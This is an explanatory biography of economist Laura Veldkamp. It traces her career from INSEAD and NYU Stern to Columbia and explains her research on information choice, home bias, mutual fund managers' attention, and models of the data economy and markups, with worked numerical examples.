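# Laura Veldkamp's career and research, from information frictions to the economics of data and AI

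## Education, first posts and research on information choice, 1996–2011

Laura Veldkamp is an American economist who studies how people and firms get information, what they choose to learn, and how those choices affect prices and investment. She is the Leon G. Cooperman Professor of Finance and Economics at Columbia Business School in New York. Her recent work treats data, the raw material of AI, as something that firms produce and own. This work grew out of earlier research, mostly from the 2000s, on lenders and investors with incomplete information.

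According to her July 2026 CV, Veldkamp earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and economics from Northwestern University in 1996 and a PhD in Economic Analysis and Policy from Stanford's Graduate School of Business in 2001. She was then an assistant professor at INSEAD, the business school outside Paris, from 2001 to 2003, teaching macroeconomics to MBA students. Many short biographies omit this first post. She joined New York University's Stern School of Business in 2003 and received tenure in 2008, as an associate professor according to an older CV from April 2023. She spent 2006–2007 as a Kenen Fellow in Princeton's economics department and 2010–2011 as a National Fellow at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford.

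### Signals and beliefs

An information friction is anything that keeps people or firms from knowing everything relevant to their decisions. Economists model this partial knowledge with signals, which are noisy observations of something unknown, such as a company's profit next year. An analyst's forecast is a signal of this kind if it is right on average but off by some random amount. The larger the variance of the error, the less useful the signal. Economists often find it easier to work with precision, which is one divided by the variance, so higher precision means less uncertainty.

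Bayesian updating is the rule for combining a prior belief (what someone thought beforehand) with new signals. When distributions are normal and errors are independent, the precision of the new belief is the sum of the precisions of the prior and the signal, and the new best guess is the average of the old guess and the signal, weighted by their precisions.

Suppose an investor expects a company to earn $10 million, with a variance of 4 and therefore a precision, the inverse of variance, of 0.25. The investor then sees a forecast of $12.5 million with an error variance of 1, so its precision is also 1. Adding the two precisions gives 1.25, which lowers the variance to 0.8, and the investor's best guess rises to $12 million. A second forecast of the same quality raises precision to 2.25 and lowers the variance to 0.44. The first forecast reduced the variance by 3.2 and the second by only 0.36,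 and each further one would reduce it by less. The variance falls by the same amount whether a forecast is good or bad news.

In this example, the forecasts are given. Much of Veldkamp's early research is about where forecasts come from and why there are more of them at some times, and about some assets, than others.

### Information as a by-product of lending

Mexican lending rates rose from 21% to 91% in the four months after the 1994 peso crisis, then took 33 months to come back down. In *Slow Boom, Sudden Crash*, Veldkamp (2004) noted the same lopsided pattern in almost every emerging market and traced it to information that economic activity produces. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in October 2005. Veldkamp wrote an earlier version, *Slow Boom, Big Crash*, at Stanford. In the acknowledgements, she thanks the growth theorist Paul Romer and the macroeconomist Tom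 Sargent for their advice.

The model describes a loan market. Each period, entrepreneurs either borrow to start a venture or work for a fixed wage. The economy is in a good or a bad state, which nobody observes directly and which has a small chance of switching each period. Ventures succeed more often in the good state. Everyone sees which ventures succeed and which fail, and updates their beliefs about the state by Bayes' rule.

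Lenders compete until they make no profit, so the lending rate ρ satisfies θ(1 + ρ) = 1 + r, where θ is the perceived chance that a venture succeeds and r is the riskless rate. When people are optimistic, θ is high and loans are cheap, so many entrepreneurs borrow and their ventures produce many observations. Few borrow when people are pessimistic, which leaves little to observe.

In a made-up example, ventures succeed 80% of the time in the good state and 20% in the bad one. During a boom, ten ventures are running and lenders are 90% sure that the state is good. The state then turns bad and eight of the ten fail. By Bayes' rule, the lenders' confidence that the state is good falls to about 0.2% in a single period, and lending rates jump. During a slump, one venture is running and lenders are only 10% sure that the state is good. When the state turns good and the venture succeeds, their confidence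 rises to only about 31%, so the recovery has to wait for more ventures.

Veldkamp proved that the asymmetry comes from the changing number of signals. If people see the same number of signals every period, and good and bad news are equally informative, large rises and falls in the lending rate are equally likely. If the number of signals depends on how much people invest, the largest possible rise is bigger than the largest possible fall.

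Veldkamp compared her model with monthly bond yields from 13 emerging markets between 1994 and 2000. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and here it is positive when yields make many small declines and a few very large jumps. It was 2.90 in the data and 2.35 in the calibrated model. A version with a constant flow of information, in which bad news was more informative than good, gave 0.93.

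That comparison is imprecise. When Veldkamp resampled the bond data, the probability of negative skewness was 4.1%, so a 95% interval around 2.90 includes negative values as well as 0.93. Another test, which checks whether a series has the same statistical properties when run backwards, does distinguish the two versions. The bond yields and the main model fail it, while the constant-information version passes.

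American business loans provide more telling evidence. Veldkamp's theory implies that safe loans should show the least asymmetry, because in a safe market most firms borrow in good times and bad, so the flow of information hardly changes. If crashes were instead sudden because failures are rare and therefore informative, safe loans should show the most. Skewness was 1.12 for loans under $100,000, which are the riskiest, 0.48 for loans between $100,000 and $1 million, and −0.23 for larger ones. This ordering fits her theory, although there are only three size classes and size is only a proxy for risk.

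### Information for sale

In the loan-market model, nobody pays for information. *Media Frenzies in Markets for Financial Information* (Veldkamp 2006) added sellers of information. Veldkamp was already working on the paper at INSEAD, where she wrote a draft in June 2003 (Veldkamp 2003).

The paper starts from a 1980 model by Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, in which investors can buy a signal about an asset at a fixed price. As more investors buy the signal, the asset's own price reveals more of it to everyone else, who then have less reason to pay for it. In a later draft of the paper, Veldkamp (2005) changed one assumption. Following Romer's work on growth, she assumed that information is expensive to discover and almost free to copy. A journalist has to do the reporting only once, however many people read the story. With free entry, competing sellers can charge no more than average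 cost, so the price of the story falls as more people buy it. She illustrates this with the *New York Times*, a single issue of which costs less than an issue of the *Economist* or the academic journal *Econometrica*, and far less than a consultant's report on one firm.

While there are few buyers, the falling price of information dominates and each purchase encourages more, but the opposing Grossman–Stiglitz effect takes over once there are many. Coverage therefore jumps between almost nothing and a great deal instead of growing smoothly.

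The jump tends to come when the asset is already valuable. Knowing whether an investment will gain or lose half its value is worth more to someone with $100 at stake than to someone with $10. Once the information is available, investors face less risk in holding the asset and will pay more for it on average, even though the news is as likely to be bad as good. Veldkamp calls the resulting surge in price a frenzy. When there are several markets and readers can follow only a limited number of stories, coverage concentrates on a few markets, and markets with identical prospects end up with different prices. In her simulations, adding a market for information raised the variance of asset prices by half.

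To test this, she counted weekly *Financial Times* stories about 23 emerging markets from 1989 to 2002 and compared the counts with share prices. When the return index for a country's shares moved by 50% in a week, the paper ran about 15 extra stories. More stories were associated with higher prices and with greater price differences across countries. These differences are the most direct evidence for the mechanism, because if information had a fixed cost, investors would read about a wider range of countries and prices would not diverge.

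It is harder to say how much the coverage itself moved prices. Thailand had 3.8 stories a week in 1989–1992 and 19.8 in 1996–1997, while its index rose from 164 to 243. By Veldkamp's estimates, the extra coverage accounts for 28% of that rise if the relation is causal. She conceded that no valid instrument for news exists, meaning nothing that shifts coverage without also affecting prices by another route. Her evidence for some causal effect is indirect. For example, past coverage helps to predict prices, and coverage is higher when prices are high relative to dividends, which one would not expect if the press merely followed risk. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the estimated effect of news on prices was almost five times as large when she estimated the two equations jointly as when she estimated the price equation alone.

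### Why investors stay at home

Investors who put most of their money into their own country's shares give up an easy way to reduce risk. Economists call this home bias, and measure it against the world market portfolio, in which each country is weighted by its share of world market value. Governments have removed most of the barriers to moving money abroad that might once have explained home bias. Another explanation is that people know more about companies near home, but they could also learn about foreign ones. *Information Immobility and the Home Bias Puzzle*, which Veldkamp wrote with Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, then a finance professor at Stern, answers that objection. They first circulated the paper in 2004 and published it in the *Journal of Finance* in June 2009.

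Most earlier models of markets in which some investors know more than others left out information choice, the decision of what to learn when learning is costly or attention is limited. A few newer ones dealt with how much investors learn about one risky asset. Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp asked instead which assets investors learn about, as they explained in a 2008 account for Stern's readers. In their two-country model, investors start with slightly more precise beliefs about home assets than foreigners have, from what they happen to see around them. They then decide what to study before deciding what to buy.

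In the model, an investor's capacity to learn limits how far he or she can reduce the overall variance of his or her beliefs, so capacity multiplies precision instead of adding a fixed amount to it. For example, if an investor's precision is 0.5 for home shares and 0.4 for foreign ones, and he or she has enough capacity to double one of the two, using it on home shares adds 0.5, while using it on foreign shares adds only 0.4. Because the investor starts out knowing more about home shares, studying them further is a little more productive.

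Prices also make it most profitable for investors to learn more about assets they already know better than the average investor does. Prices reflect what the average investor knows, so an investor profits by knowing something the average investor does not. If an American learns that a French company will do well, French investors probably know it too, and their buying has already raised the share price.

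Learning about shares and holding them then reinforce each other. Better information makes home shares less risky for an investor without lowering their average return, so the investor plans to hold more of them. The more shares an investor plans to hold, the more useful it is to study them, so the small initial gap widens until capacity runs out. According to the abstract of *Information Immobility and the Home Bias Puzzle* (2009), home investors could learn what foreigners know but choose not to.

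The whole argument depends on the link between studying and buying, as Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp showed by removing it. When they made investors treat their portfolios as fixed while deciding what to learn, the investors studied whatever they were most uncertain about, which meant foreign assets, and the home advantage shrank. The obvious reply relies on this intuition, which holds only for people who do not think ahead to what they will buy.

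Investors in *Media Frenzies* all buy the same information because a published story gets cheaper as more people read it. In the home bias model, investors avoid learning what others know. Each has to process information alone, so studying the same thing as others doesn't make it any easier, and only the drawback of shared knowledge remains.

In a numerical example, a small advantage in all home assets produced a home bias of between 5% and 46%, depending on capacity. On this scale, zero means holding the world portfolio and 100% means holding nothing foreign. When each investor's advantage lay in one local asset, the bias reached 76%, the figure for American portfolios. The modeller chooses capacity, and a high enough value might produce almost any bias. The extra returns that investors earn on local shares constrain this choice, and they are consistent with the capacity needed for 76%.

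The remaining evidence is indirect, because nobody can observe what an investor knows. The model predicts what investors know from features of the assets, and Veldkamp and her coauthor compared the implications with findings on analysts' forecasts, investors' portfolios and returns, and asset prices. Other theories might explain each of these facts on its own, but they argued that theirs accounts for all of them, including the preference for nearby companies within a single country.

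They also addressed the objection that people could pay a single fund manager to learn on behalf of many. They answered that clients find it easier to check on a manager who starts with the same local knowledge as them, and that such a manager would specialize at home for the same reasons the clients would. They only sketched this argument and left the modelling to later work.

The paper won the Financial Management Association's prize for the best paper in investments in 2005, four years before publication, and a first prize from Stern's Glucksman Institute in 2006. In a later paper, Rosen Valchev still called home bias especially puzzling and listed Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp's explanation alongside others, such as the idea that home shares protect people against losses in their wages. *There's No Place Like Home* applied the theory to investors in local real estate. The main competing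 explanation there is familiarity bias, the idea that people may buy nearby property simply because it feels familiar, even if they have no better information about it.

### The 2011 textbook

By 2011 there was enough of this research for Veldkamp to write a graduate textbook, *Information Choice in Macroeconomics and Finance*. According to the publisher, she starts from what people would choose to know and then works out how they would use it, whereas most theories take their knowledge as given. The book teaches Bayesian updating and ways to measure information. It then separates settings in which people gain from acting alike, such as firms setting prices, from those in which they gain from acting differently, such as investors choosing shares. Veldkamp's 2009 paper with Christian Hellwig, *Knowing What Others Know*, belongs to the first group and the home bias paper to the second. A final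 chapter covers ways to infer what people know from observable data, including how far their forecasts differ.

Hayoung Gim (2013), in *Information Choice in Macroeconomics and Finance by Laura L. Veldkamp*, recommended the book to students looking for a dissertation topic but warned that it demands a lot of mathematics. The German economist Christian Merkl (2012), whose own macroeconomic models had until then assumed perfect information, reviewed it for the *Journal of Economics* in *Veldkamp, L.: Information Choice in Macroeconomics and Finance*. Merkl called the book "well structured and well written" and praised it for connecting separate lines of research. But Merkl noted that some of the theories lacked empirical support and that recent data on individual firms contradicted sticky-information models, in which firms update what they know only now and then. Merkl also doubted that the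 choice of what to learn is the main cause of large economic swings, and thought that institutions and labor market frictions might explain them just as well.

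## From investors' attention to financial data, and the move to Columbia, 2011–2022

In the home bias paper, investors choose which country's companies to study. Veldkamp and Van Nieuwerburgh next worked with Marcin Kacperczyk, a colleague at Stern, to ask whether managers of American mutual funds change what they study as the state of the economy changes. By the end of the decade, Veldkamp had turned to asking how much data investors have, which companies it covers, and what it is worth to them.

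### What fund managers study

A fund manager can beat the market by stock picking or by market timing. Stock picking means holding more of a company's shares before they do unusually well, and market timing means taking more market risk before the whole market rises and less before it falls. Earlier researchers had found some stock picking among the best managers but little market timing, and had assumed that each manager has a fixed amount of either talent. Kacperczyk, Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp (2013) argued instead in their slides *Attention Allocation* that "skill is information", and that a manager can collect different information in a boom and in a recession.

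They had set out the theory in *Rational Attention Allocation Over the Business Cycle* (2009), which *Econometrica* published under a new title in March 2016. In their model, a company's payoff is f = μ + bz + e, where μ is the payoff everyone expects, z is a shock to the whole economy, b is the company's exposure to that shock, and e is news about the company alone. A skilled manager has a fixed total precision to divide between signals about z and signals about each company's e. In a recession z becomes more volatile, so a signal about it removes more uncertainty. Investors also demand more compensation for bearing risk, which makes learning about z even more valuable, because z affects the whole portfolio while e affects only one holding. Managers should therefore study the economy in recessions and individual companies in booms.

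In the home bias model, capacity multiplies precision. In this model, it adds a fixed amount to precision, so already knowing more about one subject gives a manager no reason to specialize in it.

Nobody can observe attention, so the three economists looked for its effects on what funds held. Funds' holdings moved more closely with surprises in industrial production during recessions, and more closely with surprises in companies' earnings during expansions.

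*Time-Varying Fund Manager Skill*, published in the *Journal of Finance* in August 2014, split funds' returns into timing and picking. Suppose a fund keeps 3% of its money in a share that makes up 2% of the market and usually moves 1.5 times as much as the market. If the market falls 10%, the share would be expected to fall 15%, so the extra 1% loses the fund 0.15% on timing. If the share falls only 12%, the extra 1% also gains the fund 0.03% on picking. Across 3,477 funds between 1980 and 2005, the timing measure was 1.67 percentage points a year higher in recessions than in expansions, and the picking measure was 1.75 points lower.

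The quarter of funds that picked stocks best in expansions also timed the market in recessions, while the other funds did not. These top funds beat the rest by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points a year before expenses, after adjusting for risk. Kacperczyk and colleagues used this pattern to build an index for finding good managers in advance. The index weights a fund's timing by the current probability of a recession and its stock picking by the probability of no recession. Funds one standard deviation higher on the index returned 2.3% more over the next year, after expenses and adjusting for market exposure, and 1.1% more after further adjustments for the types of shares they held.

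Funds' portfolios differed more in recessions, as Kacperczyk and colleagues had predicted, because managers then rely less on what everyone knows and more on their own signals. Other theories explain some of the findings, but not always this one. Young managers who fear for their jobs may copy one another, for example, but that would make portfolios more alike in recessions, when the fear should be greatest. The main weakness of the evidence is that it covers only four recessions. The sample has about 250,000 monthly observations of funds, but only 38 of its 312 months fall in those recessions.

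### Learning the odds of disaster

Fund managers in this model don't know which shock will come next, but they know how likely each one is. Veldkamp dropped that assumption in her work with Julian Kozlowski, later of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and Venky Venkateswaran of Stern. In their paper *The Tail that Wags the Economy* (2015), published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in August 2020, people estimate the odds from past data, as a statistician would. The three economists wanted to explain why American output per person in 2014 was still about 12% below its pre-crisis trend, long after financial markets had calmed down.

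Suppose people estimate the chance of a disaster by counting past ones. They have records for the 60 years from 1950 to 2009, and only the last two years were disastrous. Their estimate jumps from zero to 2 in 60, or 3.3%. After 30 quiet years, it is still 2 in 90, or 2.2%. If disasters instead keep coming at the estimated rate, one more occurs in those 30 years and the estimate stays at 3.3%.

Kozlowski and colleagues applied a smoothed version of this count to data on the value of American business capital. With data up to 2007, the estimated chance of a year in which capital loses more than a tenth of its value was almost zero. Adding 2008 and 2009 raised it to about 2.5%. In their model, firms borrow and can go bankrupt, so a greater fear of disaster makes borrowing more expensive, and firms invest and hire less. Long-run output falls by about 11% and the capital stock by 15%. When people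 in the model know the odds from the start, the same crisis sets off an investment boom as firms replace lost capital, and the economy recovers.

Even if no further crisis occurs, output in the model stays almost as low for 30 years, because ordinary years reveal little about extreme events. If people instead assumed that shocks follow a normal distribution, they would use every ordinary year to revise the odds of a disaster, and their fear would fade sooner.

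An obvious objection is that Americans had already lived through the Great Depression. Because the capital data start in 1950, the authors used the postwar figures as a stand-in for 1890–1949 and added a crash in 1929. Doubling the record in this way weakened the lasting effect only modestly. That is reassuring about the model, but it can't show what people in 2008 remembered of the 1930s. As evidence on beliefs, the authors cited stock option prices, which still implied a raised risk of a large fall in share prices after general measures of uncertainty had fallen back. They conceded that other patterns, such as low interest rates, fit both their theory and rival ones. In 2020 Veldkamp presented their application of the idea to Covid-19 at the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole symposium.

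### Columbia and other posts

Veldkamp became a full professor at Stern in 2015, according to her April 2023 CV. In 2018 she moved to Columbia, where she now holds the Cooperman chair. She co-edited the *Journal of Economic Theory* from 2016 to 2019 and was an advisory editor of the *Journal of Financial Economics* from 2021 to 2023. She has been an associate editor of *Econometrica* since 2021. In 2023 she listed that term as ending in 2024, and she now lists it as running to 2027.

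Veldkamp has been a faculty research fellow of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a non-profit network of economists, since 2008. The NBER circulates its members' papers before journals have reviewed them, and *The Tail that Wags the Economy* reached readers this way five years before publication. An NBER committee also dates American recessions, and economists generally use its dates, including in the fund manager papers. She has served since 2022 on the membership committees of the NBER's programs in asset pricing and in economic fluctuations and growth.

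The Society for the Advancement of Economic Theory made her a fellow in 2020, the Econometric Society in 2022 and the Finance Theory Group in 2023. She sat on the American Finance Association's board from 2021 to 2024 and chaired its governance committee.

Veldkamp joined a monetary policy panel at the New York Fed in 2018 and its economic advisory panel in 2019. Since 2021 she has also been on an advisory panel of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Columbia Business School's profile, *Laura Veldkamp*, still describes her as a New York Fed adviser, but according to her July 2026 CV that role ended in 2022.

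### More data about large companies

Veldkamp's main collaborator on data has been Maryam Farboodi, a finance economist who was at Princeton when they began and later moved to MIT's Sloan School of Management. In a talk, Farboodi (2022) treated their joint papers as one body of work, in which people use data to predict something uncertain. She said economists had been slow to study data partly because nobody can observe it directly and it is hard to value.

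*Big Data in Finance and the Growth of Large Firms*, which Farboodi and Veldkamp wrote with Juliane Begenau of Stanford, appeared in the *Journal of Monetary Economics* in August 2018. The share of American jobs at firms with fewer than 100 employees had fallen from 40% to 35% in three decades, and the three economists asked whether investors' use of data had helped large firms grow relative to small ones.

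They started from the fund manager model but let investors' capacity to process data grow with the speed of computers, at 36.8% a year. They also assumed that investors cannot process more data about a company than it has produced by doing business. More computing power therefore does little to help them judge a young, small firm.

Data helps a company by lowering its cost of capital, the return it has to offer investors. In the model, a share sells for less than its expected payoff, and the average discount is ρ × V × x, where ρ is investors' aversion to risk, V is the variance of the average investor's beliefs about the payoff, and x is the number of shares. If all investors saw the forecast in the earlier updating example, which cut the variance from 4 to 0.8, the discount would shrink by four-fifths.

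The authors simulated a large company and one a fifth of its size, starting in 1980. The large company's cost of capital fell from around 50% of expected earnings per share to almost 1%. The small one could not benefit much until it had built up a track record. When the authors removed the limit on data, it caught up quickly.

The simulated effect is far too big. In the simulation, large firms grew 32 percentage points faster than small ones over their first five years if both entered in 1980, and 53 points faster if both entered in 2000. Among listed American companies, the gap in market value growth was 1 point before 1980 and 9 points between 1980 and 2007. Begenau and colleagues had also chosen the limit on data to give their mechanism "a shot at meaningful results", and concluded only that big data is "a force with some potential".

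In a published comment, Bryan Routledge (2018) noted that big data may affect firm size directly, through firms' investment, and not just through the cost of finance. Begenau and her coauthors had suggested studying how firms use data to improve their products, and valuing data as an asset that firms can store and sell.

### Data about other investors' trades

Investors also collect data about one another. A pension fund might sell shares because it needs cash, not because it has bad news about the company. The sale lowers the price, and an investor who recognizes why the fund is selling can buy cheaply. Knowing which trades are uninformed also helps the investor infer from the rest of a price movement what better-informed people know.

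Farboodi and Veldkamp (2019) modelled the choice between data about companies and data about trades in *Long Run Growth of Financial Data Technology*, which the *American Economic Review* published in August 2020. At first, when technology is poor, investors study companies. Hardly anyone is well informed, so almost every trade is uninformed and investors don't need data to distinguish informed trades from uninformed ones. As technology improves and more trades reflect information, data about trades becomes valuable. For a while, using this data makes it more valuable still, because investors trade on what they learn from prices, which adds information to prices and makes learning from them more profitable. Once both kinds of data are abundant, the disadvantage of knowing what others know again outweighs this effect, and the two grow in proportion.

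In the calibrated model, price informativeness (how well today's price predicts a company's later earnings) keeps rising even while research on companies declines, because the average investor learns more from prices. Critics of data-driven trading fear that prices will instead become less accurate if investors study each other rather than companies.

But the results also weaken a common defence of such trading, that it makes markets more liquid, so that an uninformed sale moves the price less. Anyone who buys a share must later sell it, at a price that depends on what future investors know. The more data those investors have, the more strongly that price will react to news, and the harder it is to predict now. This added risk can cancel out the benefit of better data today and leave liquidity stagnant. The result depends on shares lasting for more than one period, which most earlier models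 of information choice had ruled out. Farboodi and Veldkamp left out traders who place rapid orders to hide information from others, a practice that could make prices less accurate.

### Which companies the data is about

That model has only one risky asset, so it cannot show which companies investors have data about. Other researchers had found that the share prices of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, had become better at predicting earnings. In *Where Has All the Big Data Gone?*, Farboodi, Matray and Veldkamp (2018) attributed most of that improvement to the companies in the index getting larger. In a later draft with Venkateswaran (2019), they reported that prices' predictive power had risen for large growth companies but was flat or falling for smaller companies and those with less growth potential.

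Informative prices do not necessarily mean that investors have more data, however. In the version that the *Review of Financial Studies* published in July 2022, Farboodi, Matray and colleagues (2022) derived how strongly a share price responds to news about the company's dividends:

B = r/(r − g) × (1 − V/V₀)

V₀ is the variance of beliefs about the dividend before investors see any data or prices, V is the variance afterwards, r is one plus the interest rate and g is one plus the growth rate of dividends. If the interest rate is 5%, the first factor is 21 for a company whose dividends stay constant and 52.5 for one whose dividends grow by 3% a year. The growth company's price therefore responds two and a half times as strongly to the same news, even if investors have equally good data about both companies. The authors estimated growth and volatility separately and removed their effects,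 so that the resulting measure reflected only investors' data.

Across about 50 years of American share prices, the measure grew strongly for large, high-growth companies and stagnated for most others. Changes in growth and volatility alone would have made the prices of large, high-growth companies less informative, but the increase in data more than offset this effect.

In the 2018 model with Begenau, small firms have too little data to process. Here the explanation is that investors have less to gain from data about small firms. Data about a larger company is worth more because investors can put more money behind what they learn, and growth magnifies the effect. As big companies became relatively bigger, data about them became more valuable. If data also lowers their cost of capital, as in the 2018 paper, the two trends reinforce each other, and it is hard to say how much each caused the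 other.

The new measure's accuracy depends on the model behind it, though the number of analysts following different companies shows a similar divergence. The measure also covers only data about individual companies. Farboodi and colleagues assumed that every investor already knows the shock common to all companies, which fund managers seem to study in recessions. They defended this focus by noting that more than 90% of the price variation in their sample was specific to single stocks.

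### What data is worth to an investor

Theory can rank data by value more easily than it can assign a dollar value. An investor's profit from a data set depends on who else has it, who has similar data and how aggressively they trade, and nobody could collect all those facts. *Valuing Financial Data* (2022), which Farboodi, Veldkamp and Venkateswaran wrote with Dhruv Singal, then a doctoral student at Columbia, offers a way around this problem. What other investors know affects a buyer of data only through prices and returns, so the buyer can use the average and variability of past returns, and how well the new data predicts them, to calculate the most that he or she should pay. That amount is specific to the investor and may differ from the market price.

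That amount varies widely. In a December 2021 draft of the paper, the authors listed an investor's portfolio size, risk aversion, trading horizon and investment style among the reasons. Data that adds 0.1% to annual returns is worth $1,000 a year to someone with $1 million to invest and $1 million to a fund with $1 billion, provided that the fund can trade without moving prices against itself. In the published version, Farboodi, Singal and colleagues (2025) inferred that demand for data probably responds little to its price. When buyers' valuations differ widely, a slightly lower price would persuade few more of them to buy.

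In a discussion of *Valuing Financial Data*, Asaf Manela (2022) listed only a handful of earlier empirical estimates of what information is worth to investors, including some of Manela's own and *Where Has All the Data Gone?*. The paper won the Swiss Finance Institute's 2022 prize for the best working paper in finance, and the *Review of Financial Studies* published it online in July 2024.

In all these papers, investors own the data and use it to judge companies. In a June 2019 draft, *A Growth Model of the Data Economy*, Farboodi and Veldkamp had meanwhile begun to model companies that produce and use data themselves.

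## Data as a product, a payment and an asset, 2021–2026

The 2019 draft became *A Model of the Data Economy*, which Farboodi and Veldkamp circulated through the NBER in 2021 and is forthcoming in the *Review of Economic Studies*. In the latest version, from June, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026) define data as information that transactions generate and that firms use to make predictions. This includes a supermarket's sales records but not patents. They cite *Slow Boom, Sudden Crash* as an earlier model in which economic activity produces information. In that model everyone sees the information, but in the newer one each firm owns its data and can sell it, which gives the firm a reason to produce more.

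### From sales to better predictions

Each firm in the model has to make business decisions, such as how much stock to order or how many people to hire, without knowing the best choice. The closer the firm comes to the best choice, the better its product. The best choice changes as conditions drift over time, and part of it depends on chance events that no data can predict.

Sales give a firm signals about future conditions. A firm that sells more gets more signals and predicts better, so its product improves. This gives the firm reason to produce more, which brings in still more data. Farboodi and Veldkamp call this a data feedback loop.

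They measure a firm's data by its stock of knowledge, Ω, which is the precision of its forecast of current conditions. In a July 2024 draft, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2024) derived how this stock changes from one period to the next. For a firm that neither buys nor sells data, next period's stock is

Ω′ = 1/(ρ²/Ω + σ²) + n/s²

ρ measures how strongly today's conditions persist, σ² is the variance of new changes in conditions, n is the number of new data points, and s² is the variance of the error in each. The first term is what remains of the old knowledge after conditions change. The second is the precision of the new data, which the firm adds by Bayesian updating.

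Suppose ρ is 1 and σ² is 0.1. A firm with a stock of 1 has a forecast variance of 1. Drift in conditions raises the variance to 1.1, which reduces the stock to 0.91, a loss of 9%. A firm with a stock of 10 has a variance of 0.1. The same drift doubles that to 0.2, so the firm loses half its stock. Precise knowledge goes out of date faster, and in this example the firm with ten times the knowledge needs 55 times as much new data to maintain it. Knowledge also loses value faster in volatile conditions, so data about where customers live should last longer than data about share orders. Under accounting rules, firms write off all data over three years, like software, regardless of these differences.

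A small firm's stock of knowledge can grow at an increasing rate. In a made-up example with the same drift, product quality is 2 minus the variance of the firm's forecast, and the precision of the new data it collects each period is the square root of quality. With a stock of 0.6, the firm makes poor products, sells little and adds 0.54 to its stock after depreciation. With a stock of 1, it adds 0.91. With a stock of 4, it adds only 0.18, because better forecasts can hardly improve the product and the firm loses more than a quarter of its knowledge each period. Growth stops at a stock of about 4.4.

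Farboodi and Veldkamp proved this S-shaped path for a single new firm entering an economy of mature ones, and only under certain conditions, such as a low cost of adjusting to more data. For other parameter values, the gains diminish from the start. When all firms start with little data and grow together, good products are scarce and sell at high prices, which speeds up every firm's growth.

The feedback loop suggests that large firms will pull away from small ones. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2021) listed "why firm size is diverging" among the things their model explains in the abstract of their working paper, but they left this out of the 2026 abstract. In *Data Economy and Market Concentration in a Model of Firm Dynamics*, Teruki Konishi (2026) put their model into a standard framework in which firms enter and leave the market, and found that better data technology first raises the largest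 firms' share of sales and then lowers it.

### Selling at a loss and paying with data

A new firm without data may make products too poor to sell at a profit. It then has to produce at a loss or buy data until it can predict well enough to make a profit. Farboodi and Veldkamp compare this to Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion before it made a profit. Investors may value such a firm highly even though its accounts show few assets, because accounting rules leave out data the firm generated itself. In a simulation, the share of a young firm's market value missing from its accounts rises from 15% to 30%.

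The same reasoning explains data barter, in which a customer gives a firm data in exchange for a lower price. If a cup of coffee costs a café $4 to provide and the record of the sale is worth 50 cents to the café, competition will push the price down to $3.50. If the record were worth $4, the coffee would be free, as many apps are. Firms offer the discount to make more sales and so collect more data.

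When Farboodi and Veldkamp added households to the model, they found that firms produce and trade the right amount of data for society in the long run, even though many firms can use the same data at once. But if firms use data to take customers from one another, each ignores the harm to its rivals, and firms produce too many goods and trade too much data.

### Whether data can sustain growth

In the example above, quality can never exceed 2, however much data the firm collects, because a forecast error cannot fall below zero. More generally, Farboodi and Veldkamp proved that better prediction alone can sustain growth only if perfect forecasts would make infinite output possible and nothing that matters for production is truly random. They find both conditions implausible. Even a society that knew tomorrow's conditions exactly could produce today at most what it would otherwise have produced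 tomorrow, which is finite.

This result depends on what firms use data for. In *Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy* (2021), by Lin William Cong, Danxia Xie and Longtian Zhang, firms use consumers' data to innovate, and the economy can keep growing. Farboodi and Veldkamp object that models of this kind treat data as a direct boost to productivity. They accept this approach for studying growth and privacy, but say it misses the tension between increasing and diminishing returns that determines the value of data.

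Farboodi and Veldkamp allow that data used in research could sustain growth. In an extension of their model, forecast accuracy determines how much a product improves each period, and the firm keeps all earlier improvements. With a forecast variance of 0.5, the firm in the example has a quality of 1.5 in every period. In the extension, its quality would rise by about 1.5 each period and reach 15 after ten. Equal steps become smaller relative to the total, however, so steady percentage growth requires each improvement to multiply the quality already reached. Farboodi and Veldkamp conclude that statisticians should measure data used for research separately. They add that the extension makes sense only if information from transactions can help people discover new technologies. Veldkamp and Chung's 2024 review, *Data and the Aggregate Economy*, also covers innovation as one of several uses of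 data.

AI's recent mathematical results make the research case more important because they show that AI can add to knowledge as well as help firms run existing processes better. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Farboodi and Veldkamp's result concerns prediction with technology held fixed, so the proof does not contradict it. The proof also does not show that sales records can drive research, since the models did not learn mathematics from them.

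### What markups measure

Farboodi and Veldkamp assume that firms are too small to influence prices. Veldkamp dropped this assumption in her work with Jan Eeckhout, an economist at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. They first circulated their paper as *Data and Market Power* in 2022 and later renamed it *Data and Markups*. Veldkamp's July 2026 CV uses the original title and lists the paper as under revision for the *American Economic Review*.

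A markup is a product's price divided by the cost of making one more unit, and economists often treat high markups as a sign of market power. In a June 2024 version of the paper, Eeckhout and Veldkamp (2024) showed how data can change markups even when firms' power over prices stays the same. Firms in their model dislike risk. Data about demand makes profits more predictable, so a firm produces more, which lowers its price and its markup. But data also makes it safer to invest in cheaper production, which lowers costs and raises the markup. Either effect can be larger, so the markup on a single product is a poor measure of how much data a firm has.

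Data has a clearer effect on the mix of products a firm makes. Suppose a firm makes two products that each cost $10 a unit. One will sell for $15 and the other for $11, but the firm doesn't know which. It makes 50 of each, spending $1,000 and bringing in $1,300 in revenue, so its overall markup is 1.3, the same as its average product markup. If data lets it make 80 of the more profitable product and 20 of the other, and prices stay the same, revenue rises to $1,420 and the overall markup to 1.42, while the average product markup stays at 1.3.

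A similar gap appears between the average firm's markup and the industry's. Firms with more data tend to invest more and grow larger, so they count for more in an industry total. If the informed firm in the example spends $3,000 on production and an uninformed rival spends $1,000, the average of their markups is 1.36, but the industry's revenue is 1.39 times its costs. Weighting the markups by sales gives the informed firm slightly more weight still. Eeckhout and Veldkamp therefore propose using the gaps between these measures to estimate how much data firms have.

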